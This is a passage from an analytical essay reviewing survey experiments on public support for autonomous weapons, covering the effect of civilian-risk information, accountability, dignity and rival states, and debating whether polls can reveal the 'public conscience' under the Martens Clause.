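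Among participants who read nothing extra in one experiment, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter's critique of the experiment, *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that support was 61% when the weapons were described as protecting troops and more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they were described as for attack and no more effective. The two descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so the 20-point gap doesn't show which mattered more.

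Carpenter writes that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. At most 39% could have been opposed in the version in which 61% were in favour, so the 50% figure must come from a different version or a different way of counting.

Horowitz used a convenience sample, and none of his versions described weapons that performed worse than the alternatives. He strongly suspected that such a version would have increased opposition. The experiment therefore shows that arguments for the weapons can increase support, but doesn't measure how much arguments against them could reduce it. The moral objections are also mostly about foreign civilians, and protecting them is a different kind of reason from protecting one's own troops. Horowitz and Carpenter also disagree about whether answers to such prompts reveal the public's conscience.

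### A commander with two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested how the risk to civilians affects views of autonomous weapons. The participants were 999 American adults, recruited in June 2022 through Prolific, an online survey platform. They read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, and that intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot decides what to hit, or one whose computer program decides "without further human input". Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

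The researchers wrote five versions of the text. One gave no risk figures. In another, both drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians in previous operations. A third said the same and added that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killings. In the last two, the piloted drone was either somewhat or much more likely to misidentify civilians than the autonomous one. Participants chose which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" then had to pick one.

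### From odds ratios to percentages

Only 7% of the group without risk figures chose the autonomous drone. The paper compares the groups using odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. To get from one group's percentage to the next, multiply the odds by the ratio and convert back:

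- With no risk figures, the odds are 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.0753.
- With equal risk, the odds ratio is 2.011, so the odds are 0.0753 × 2.011 = 0.151. The share is 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or about 13%.
- When the piloted drone is somewhat riskier, the ratio to the equal-risk group is 10.24, so the odds are 0.151 × 10.24 = 1.55. The share is 1.55 ÷ 2.55, or about 61%.
- When the piloted drone is much riskier, the ratio to the previous group is 1.241. The odds are 1.92 and the share is about 66%.

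These shares are slightly too low because the 7% used to calculate them is rounded. The group sizes allow a more exact calculation. The headcounts in this table reproduce all the published odds ratios.

| What participants read | Participants | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk figures | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal risk, and officers will answer for unlawful killings | 189 | 31 | 16% |
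| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 204 | 137 | 67% |

A few words about risk raised the share of people who chose the autonomous drone from 14% to 62%, which is a very large effect. That is about four and a half times as many people, not ten times as many, because the odds ratio of 10 compares odds rather than shares.

Chance could easily explain some of the smaller differences. The rise from 7% to 14% is no longer statistically significant if the researchers leave out people who failed a question about the risk figures, or weight the sample to match the American population. The rise from 62% to 67% isn't significant. With groups of this size, the true effect of the larger accuracy advantage could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14.

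Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the table also shows roughly how one population would divide, assuming that better accuracy never puts anyone off the autonomous drone. Out of 100 people, about 7 would choose the drone when given no figures, 6 more when the risk is equal, 48 more when the drone is somewhat safer for civilians, and 5 more when it is much safer. The remaining third or so would choose the pilot every time.

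### Preferring a pilot without accepting more deaths

People might choose the pilot because they assume that a machine makes more mistakes. To check, the researchers gave the version without figures to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks. On average, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Both guesses look very pessimistic. The researchers drew their scenario's risk figures from data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes is a civilian, which is a different measure but far lower than either guess.

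Participants who thought the autonomous drone was more accurate were more likely to choose it. Each percentage point in its favour multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.036, so closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or 1.89. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01. Both methods suggest that correcting the assumption about accuracy roughly doubles the odds.

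But the odds were so low to begin with that even after they doubled, 86% still chose the pilot. Fear of mistakes can't be the whole explanation, unless many participants didn't believe that the risks were equal. The most likely explanation is that most people want a person to decide when this doesn't increase the risk to civilians, and that about half of them give this up when it does. When the risks are equal, even a slight preference for a human is enough to make someone choose the pilot, so the 86% shows little about how strong that preference is.

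Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that if autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated systems at telling targets apart, "the public will support them". That goes beyond what they measured, because participants had to choose one of two drones for a strike, even if they wanted neither. Someone who favors banning autonomous weapons could still pick the autonomous drone if it were less likely to kill villagers. The experiment shows more narrowly that many people won't insist on a human pilot if that puts villagers at greater risk, which still counts against the view that public opposition is unconditional.

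### Officers who will answer for mistakes

Telling participants that officers would be accountable made no measurable difference. With that information, 16% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% without it. The researchers repeated the comparison in a larger sample and again found no effect.

In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But people who held these views were no less likely to choose that drone. When participants in the main experiment explained their choice in their own words, only 8 of the 216 who had seen no risk figures mentioned accountability. By contrast, more than half of the opponents in Ipsos's polls chose it from a list of reasons. People apparently recognise the problem when someone points it out,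 but don't base their answer on it.

The sentence about officers may also have been too weak to reassure anyone. It promised accountability for unlawful killings, but in the hardest cases, such as the drone that mistakes shadows for rifles, people die even though no one has broken the law. Participants may also have doubted that the army would keep the promise. Even if the public cares little about the responsibility gap, the gap may still exist and matter.

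### Dignity and "human hands"

To measure concern for dignity, the researchers surveyed the same participants again a month later, and 836 replied. Participants rated how much they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a proposal to have an autonomous machine execute prisoners, and said whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three answers.

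People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the population. It also wasn't statistically significant in the two groups where the piloted drone was riskier. The researchers take this as a sign that people set dignity aside when the autonomous drone would endanger fewer civilians. They may be right, but each of those groups had only about 200 people at the start and fewer a month later, so a modest link would be hard to detect.

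The score is also questionable. Anyone who agrees that only humans should kill humans has almost answered the question about the drones already, so some of the link comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The statement about terrorists is too loosely related to that question, because a person can want terrorists treated with dignity and see no difference between a missile fired by a pilot and one fired by a computer.

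Most people seem to see no difference in dignity between the two drones. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% said the two were the same in this respect. Yet 41% said being killed by the computer program was less ethical, and those people were more likely to prefer the pilot. None of the written explanations used the word "dignity". One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands".

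That comment is close to what Heyns and Sparrow argue, although its author didn't use their terms. Some of the public may therefore share this objection without thinking of it as a matter of dignity, which complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice that campaigners put dignity first. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend combining the argument that such killing is inherently wrong with the argument about accidents.

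### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

Most of these experiments used American participants and terrorist targets, and people may accept methods against terrorists that they would reject against other enemies. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Mind over Metal*). They varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what participants were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

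Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, where some of the researchers work. The kind of enemy had no significant effect, so it is less likely that Boko Haram's reputation produced the results of the American experiment.

Chinese participants were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries. In Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, Chinese respondents also rated the autonomous defence system higher than respondents in any other country except Taiwan. So people in different countries can start from different levels of support and still respond to the same information in the same direction. The German and Chinese governments might both gain support by showing that their weapons were more accurate, but the German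 government would probably have more people left to persuade.

### Moral convictions that depend on results

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that whether a person holds a view as a moral conviction is separate from whether the view concerns what the weapon inherently is or what results it has. Dividing opponents into people with moral objections, whom no evidence will move, and people with practical objections, whom evidence might, treats these as one question. The answers to the two questions combine into four kinds of reasoning, which an earlier draft, *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), called operational outcome, moral outcome, moral instinct and technology scepticism.

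Four people who tell a pollster that they oppose autonomous weapons might have four different reasons, corresponding roughly to the four labels. A retired officer thinks the weapons don't yet work well enough to win battles. A nurse thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians than necessary. A priest thinks a machine must never choose whom to kill, and an engineer simply distrusts new gadgets. If a trial showed that the machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, the nurse should change her mind, although her objection is as moral as the priest's. The result should not change the priest's mind, and the officer would want to know whether the machines win battles.

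Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had a mixture of reasons, and that some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons protected civilians. This fits the experiment with the two drones, where many participants who chose the safer machine may have been acting on a strong moral conviction that armies should not kill villagers by mistake.

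It also affects how to read polls that ask whether autonomous weapons are "morally unacceptable". Jungherr and colleagues wanted to measure opposition on principle, not opposition that depends on results. But the nurse could sincerely agree with their statement as long as she believes machines kill more civilians. So we can't tell from a high average how many people are like the nurse and how many are like the priest.

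### What other countries are doing

Opinion also shifts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts and 39% supported it. Opposition was lower if another country was developing such weapons.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear can explain the effect of learning about rivals, but it hardly explains why allies' programs would raise support. People may also take other countries' interest as a sign that the weapons work. Similarly, participants in a study by Kramer and colleagues became more willing to let computers run kidney exchanges when they heard that computers already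 did.

Competition from other countries did not change people's support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone can reasonably want their army to have whatever the enemy has and still prefer that neither side had it.

A rival's programme doesn't make a machine better at judging the value of a life, so people who accept autonomous weapons because a rival is developing them weren't applying an absolute rule against having them. They could still have an absolute rule against using them, since these questions were about development, and a country might build the weapons to deter an attack without intending to use them first.

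### How much better must a machine be?

The experiment with two drones compared groups, so it couldn't find the point at which any one person would switch. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a trial registered in May of that year, looks for this point directly. Chan and Kurtis planned to recruit about 1,500 American adults and assign each to one of four versions. Each version is about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and the AI either acts alone or has a person who approves or can override each decision. About 375 people would therefore consider weapons with no human involvement.

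Participants first choose between the present human system and an AI system that does equally well. The AI system then improves by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and anyone who still refuses sees improvements of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For weapons, the researchers ask separately about military success, the protection of civilians and cost. They call a person who refuses every improvement on all three measures a "never-switcher". They also ask how much people would give up on one measure for an improvement on another, such as less civilian protection for a cheaper system.

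In the invented town from the earlier sections, soldiers kill 12 civilians. If an improvement in civilian protection means fewer civilian deaths, a 1% improvement there would save about one life every eight attacks. The drones kill four civilians, which would be a 67% improvement. People who switch at 75% but not at 50% would need an advantage of about that size.

By comparing weapons with judges, the trial could also show whether killing is a special case, which Bigman and Gray's results left unclear. It is also a better test of a human override than Kramer and colleagues' study, which used small groups. With 375 people in each group, the trial should be able to detect an effect about a third the size of the smallest their study could detect.

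Some features of the design may lead people to refuse more offers than they otherwise would. Participants learn at the start that the researchers will summarise the results in a letter to policymakers, including members of Congress and NATO's leaders. This is meant to make people take their answers seriously, but it gives anyone who wants a ban a reason to refuse every offer, even those they would accept in private. Someone who has already said no five times may also keep saying no to be consistent.

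To test whether people would give up money for their opinions, the researchers set aside $100 for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Participants in the weapons group can cancel the donation, halve it, leave it unchanged, raise it by half or double it. Leaving it unchanged earns a 75-cent bonus, while cancelling or doubling it earns nothing. But the researchers will carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice. With 1,500 participants, cancelling or doubling the donation costs each person an average of a twentieth of a cent, so the task is a weak test of how much anyone would give up.

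Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the answers between 15 and 29 May. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Stated error rates and real ones

In these experiments, researchers tell participants how accurate a weapon is, and nobody in the scenario disputes it. No army could give the public that certainty today. In a real debate, the defence ministry would give one figure, campaigners would give another, and people would have to decide whom to trust. The experiments show what many people would choose if they believed the machine was safer, but not what would convince them that it is.

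Such assumptions also affect polls about ordinary drones. Carpenter cites the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that many polls had inflated support for drone strikes by presenting them as legal and effective, both disputed claims. Support fell when the questions left out those claims, and fell further when they allowed for civilian casualties.

A good record might also persuade people less than the figures suggest. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite psychological research showing that people tolerate human errors much better than machine errors. Their scenario presents errors only as a percentage. Video of an autonomous drone attacking a wedding could outweigh years of good statistics, even if pilots had attacked more weddings over the same period.

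Despite these limits, random assignment gives strong evidence that the information caused the change, which an ordinary poll can't provide. The scenarios also put the two options side by side, as a real choice between weapons would, and Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment showed how much that can matter.

### People who refuse at any accuracy

Of the 204 people who read that the piloted drone was much riskier, 67 (33%) still chose it. Given the size of the group, the true figure for people like these participants is probably between 26% and 39%. The 33% is close to the 28% who preferred the doctor with the worse record in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment.

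Neither figure measures how many people would refuse the autonomous drone however accurate it was. A third could be too high, because some participants may have skimmed the text or doubted the numbers, and others might have switched if the autonomous drone had made no mistakes. But it could be too low, because participants who objected to the strike itself still had to choose a drone, and some of them may have chosen the autonomous one only to limit the harm. The larger accuracy advantage persuaded few more people than the smaller one, which suggests that many of the remaining third would be hard to persuade.

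Research on other weapons makes it plausible that such people mean what they say. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults about imaginary strikes that varied at random in weapon, effectiveness and likely civilian deaths. Civilian deaths influenced people most, but the kind of weapon mattered when everything else was equal. People liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they disliked less, even when the alternative was more effective or would kill fewer people.

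The study didn't include autonomous weapons, so nobody knows where they would fall in that order. But it shows that many people will accept some extra deaths to avoid a weapon they find abhorrent. Some of the 67 who chose the riskier pilot may likewise have accepted greater danger to the villagers so that a person would decide whom to kill.

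## Whether public opinion should decide the matter

If most Americans agreed with the 67 who chose the riskier pilot, an army that followed their wishes would put Nigerian villagers in greater danger because people thousands of kilometres away wanted a human to decide. Few people would make that decision by survey. But campaigners have a legal argument for giving the public's view some weight, and there is a separate moral argument based on consent.

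### The Martens Clause argument

The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegates couldn't agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. According to *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997), the large military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. Martens proposed a compromise in which people in cases the treaty didn't cover would keep the protection of principles drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity* (Hayashi, 2008) finds no sign that anyone then meant this as a general limit on violence in war. But later treaties repeated the clause, and it now appears in the first Additional Protocol and in the preamble of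 the CCW.

Human Rights Watch applied it to autonomous weapons in a 2018 report. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Where no treaty deals specifically with a weapon, the law refers to the dictates of public conscience.
2. Surveys, along with statements by experts and governments, reveal what that conscience requires.
3. It opposes autonomous weapons.
4. So these weapons are unlawful, or states should make them so.

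A government could object to the first step by arguing that the rules of distinction and proportionality already cover every weapon. Human Rights Watch answers that these rules cover them only in general terms. States still haven't agreed on a treaty to fill the gap.

The clause appeals to campaigners partly because a broad reading of it could rule out a weapon before anyone builds it, as Evans points out in a *Hofstra Law Review* note. To apply distinction or proportionality, by contrast, lawyers have to look at what a weapon does. Evans still calls the clause only a "tenuous but discernible threat" to autonomous weapons.

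### What judges and governments have made of the clause

On the narrow reading of the Martens Clause, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause only restates that customary law still binds governments on matters a treaty doesn't cover, so public conscience adds nothing. On the broad reading, public conscience is itself a source of law and can make a weapon illegal. On a moderate reading, judges can use public conscience to interpret unclear rules.

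States argued over these readings in 1996, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia called the clause redundant. Britain said a ban would need a separate rule of customary law. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented, asked what rule the clause contained if it was only a reminder of other rules. He looked for the public conscience in resolutions of the UN General Assembly, one of which condemned nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason". The court praised the clause as an effective way to deal with new military technology, but it didn't find that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance.

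The General Assembly's October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons only urged negotiations, which counts against the claim that these weapons are already illegal. Polls carry even less legal weight than resolutions.

The moderate reading has had more support in court. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that courts must refer to public conscience whenever a rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise", although it is not an independent source of law. The law is imprecise on how much a commander must know about the people a weapon will attack. A court could therefore use public conscience to restrict autonomous weapons without banning them, for example by ruling that an order covering 100 square kilometres for a day leaves too much to software.

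In the same case, the judges relied on the clause to find that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians, although they couldn't show that states consistently obeyed such a rule. Hayashi notes that this finding was very controversial, because some states openly reject the rule. The judges still looked for evidence of what states believed the law was, which opinion polls don't measure.

Meron, in *The Humanization of the Law of War*, thinks the Martens clause can't make a weapon unlawful by itself except in extreme cases, and warns against building "castles of sand" on it. He adds that public abhorrence has helped bring about treaties, including those on biological and chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch's best precedent is also a treaty. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, after the Red Cross had campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by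 gas in the First World War. These cases support the weaker conclusion that public revulsion is a reason for states to make new law. But blinding lasers were probably easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be, since armies had much less to lose by giving them up.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on measuring a conscience

Human Rights Watch concedes that polls alone can't establish what the public conscience requires, because question wording influences the answers and people may answer without thinking about morality. Carpenter and Horowitz argued over this in 2016. Horowitz found that support rose when he described the weapons as useful, so he concluded that it was "too early to argue" that public opposition brought them under the Martens Clause.

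In her Duck of Minerva critique, Carpenter replied that Horowitz had measured when people will abandon moral concerns for practical reasons, which a conscience is supposed to resist. In a comment under Horowitz's reply, she told him he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". She compared his scenarios to surveys that ask people to imagine a ticking bomb and assume that torture works. Some respondents then accept torture, but that doesn't show that the public has no moral objection to it. She thinks researchers should ask a plain question and let people explain their answers.

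Horowitz replied that he had tested whether opposition would survive the arguments people are likely to hear from politicians and others, and hadn't claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so their answers to a plain question may be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions with little thought behind them. Plain questions also have their own bias, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. In the longer version of his reply, Horowitz added that the clause doesn't limit conscience to moral beliefs or rule out weighing consequences.

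Carpenter seems right that we learn little about conscience from how people respond to a promise of military advantage. But she also counts protecting civilians as a moral reason to support the weapons, so by her own standard the later experiment with two drones came much closer to measuring conscience, because participants switched to the autonomous drone when it was less likely to kill villagers. She may also be too quick to treat concern for one's own troops as self-interest. A father who wants his daughter to come home alive isn't thinking only of the national interest, and the clause protects combatants as well as civilians.

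Horowitz's inference also has a gap. If opinion shifts when people learn more, researchers should be careful about saying what the public thinks, but the shift doesn't show that the public's conscience permits the weapons. A juror who changes her vote after hearing new evidence still has a conscience. Horowitz partly accepts this, since he wants a high standard for anyone who speaks for humanity on either side.

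### Anger and robots that stand guard

Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, worry that many polls measure opinions about something other than the technology they ask about. They imagine a survey question about using "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents could answer based on their opinions about terrorism, without knowing what the device was. A 2012 poll on drone strikes against terrorist suspects led to the headline "The American Public Loves Drones", but Millar and Moon think it showed only that Americans love eliminating terrorist suspects.

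A mention of terrorists could also make people angry, and anger affects moral judgment even on unrelated matters. In one experiment that Millar and Moon cite, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment for someone else's negligence. Describing a robot in human terms can instead make people more sympathetic. When the researcher Kate Darling asked people to crush a small robot with a mallet, they hesitated longer if they had heard that it had a name and liked to play. A poll question that presents a weapon as a guard or protector might have a similar effect. But Millar and Moon admit that researchers still need to find out whether these effects matter in polls about weapons.

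They consider Carpenter's survey well designed. She called the weapons "killer robots" for some randomly chosen respondents and used drier terms for others, and the wording made no difference. They distrust Horowitz's scenarios in general, but they partly defend the condition in which the weapons are more effective than every alternative, because it describes something distinctive about the technology. The condition in which the weapons pose less risk to civilians seems acceptable for the same reason. The scenario with two drones did mention Boko Haram, which may have angered participants, but every group read about the same enemy, so anger alone can't explain why the groups' answers differed so much.

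### Whose opinion counts

Even a perfectly worded survey can record a terrible opinion. Meron points out that harsh measures against Kosovars had wide support in Slobodan Milošević's Serbia, and that fascism and anti-Semitism were popular in Europe before the Second World War. Anyone who treats a majority against autonomous weapons as proof that they are wrong would also have to accept a majority in favour as proof that they are acceptable. The law could also shift with public opinion. Judge Shahabuddeen thought the content of the clause depended partly on the "outlook and tolerance levels of the international community", which could become more tolerant of these weapons.

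Researchers also rarely survey the people most at risk. Millar and Moon found that all but two of the surveys they reviewed took place only in the United States, and they want data from people who will face the weapons. A bigger poll wouldn't solve this. The 1,000 civilians in the invented town are about one in eight million of the world's people, so a random global sample of 20,000 would have roughly a one-in-400 chance of including any of them.

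Pollsters could recruit people in places like eastern Ukraine, Gaza and north-eastern Nigeria. Those people might well disagree with each other, or want the weapons for their own side and fear the other side having them. A 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, which Moon co-founded, at least asked people both whether they would support their own country using autonomous weapons rather than remotely operated ones and which kind they would rather be attacked by.

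### Killing in a people's name

The argument from consent can hold even if the majority is wrong. An army kills on behalf of its country's citizens, so it needs their authority, and they can limit what they authorise. A citizen might accept that her army kills enemy soldiers but refuse to let a machine choose whom to kill in her name. Her refusal could count even if she is wrong about the machine's accuracy, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that would have helped.

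But a patient who refuses treatment bears the consequences, while in the town they fall on civilians who have no say. If citizens approve the attack but refuse the drones, 12 civilians die instead of four. The citizens' refusal is a strong reason not to use the drones when the burden falls on the citizens themselves, through higher taxes, or on their own soldiers who agree to face greater danger. It is a much weaker reason when eight more foreigners die as a result.

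Citizens can't make a wrongful killing permissible by voting for it, since the victim hasn't agreed to it. So majority support for the weapons removes only the objection that the army is acting without its people's authority.

Someone could reply that democracies never ask voters about particular weapons, because voters elect governments to make those choices. That is a reasonable way to give consent if the public can find out what the government is doing and object. The Bakhmut test became public only two years later, so Ukrainians could not object beforehand. Surveys are also weak evidence of consent, because respondents know their answers don't authorise anything. A vote in parliament after an open debate would be much better evidence.

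### Acceptance that comes from familiarity

Kramer and colleagues suggested that seeing computers used for weighty decisions might itself lead people to accept their use. Whether such acceptance helps to justify autonomous weapons depends on how it comes about. If people see a public record of attacks and learn that the weapons rarely hit civilians, they have a good reason to accept them, though the justification then comes mostly from the record, not from their acceptance. If they only assume that an army wouldn't use weapons that don't work, they are relying on evidence they haven't seen. An army could then create public approval by fielding the weapons, and later cite polls showing that approval as a reason for using them.

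One way to tell the difference is to explain to people where their acceptance may have come from and see whether it lasts. In the kidney study, it didn't last once people were reminded that data on the computers' performance was missing.

Opposition that comes from unfamiliarity has the same weakness. Millar and Moon use the term "Terminator Bias" for answers from people who are picturing the robot from the Terminator films. A change of mind through exposure isn't always suspect, either. Horowitz mentions same-sex marriage, where exposure and information changed many people's views. But many people had come to know someone affected by the marriage laws, whereas citizens of a country that uses autonomous weapons would seldom meet anyone who lives under them.

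Familiarity would matter more directly to Sparrow's argument that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful, because what counts as disrespectful depends on social convention. But the convention would have to change among the people the robots might kill, not only among those who send them.

### What deliberation would add to a poll

Writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog (2017), Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", the sum of people's opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusions people reach through open debate. In a debate, people have to offer reasons that could convince others, which pushes them to look beyond their own interests. He doesn't want to leave the debate to experts, who often come from the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to the military.

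Suppose 200 people from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Nigeria met over several weekends. They could ask a defence ministry how it had calculated its error rate, and hear from campaigners who dispute that figure. They could question a drone pilot and a survivor of a drone strike. If they voted before and after, and wrote down their reasons, the results would show how much of the opposition to AI making the decision came from doubts about accuracy, and how much remained once people believed the figures. An American who wanted a human pilot even at greater risk to villagers would have to defend that to someone from a village like theirs.

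Deliberation also has problems. The organisers choose the witnesses, which also frames the question. The 200 participants couldn't consent on behalf of anyone else or supply the missing comparison between machines and pilots. They might end up as divided as they began. A sceptic could add that if the conclusion gets its force from good reasons, philosophers can examine those reasons without a meeting. But people who live under drones may raise considerations that philosophers miss, and a rule is easier to justify to them if they had a chance to argue against it.

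Governments have debated these weapons for over a decade, and Human Rights Watch treats their statements as further evidence of the public conscience. The positions of the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because their diplomats have had years to study the subject. But states also bargain for advantage, and the consensus rule in Geneva lets a delegation block a text without convincing anyone else.
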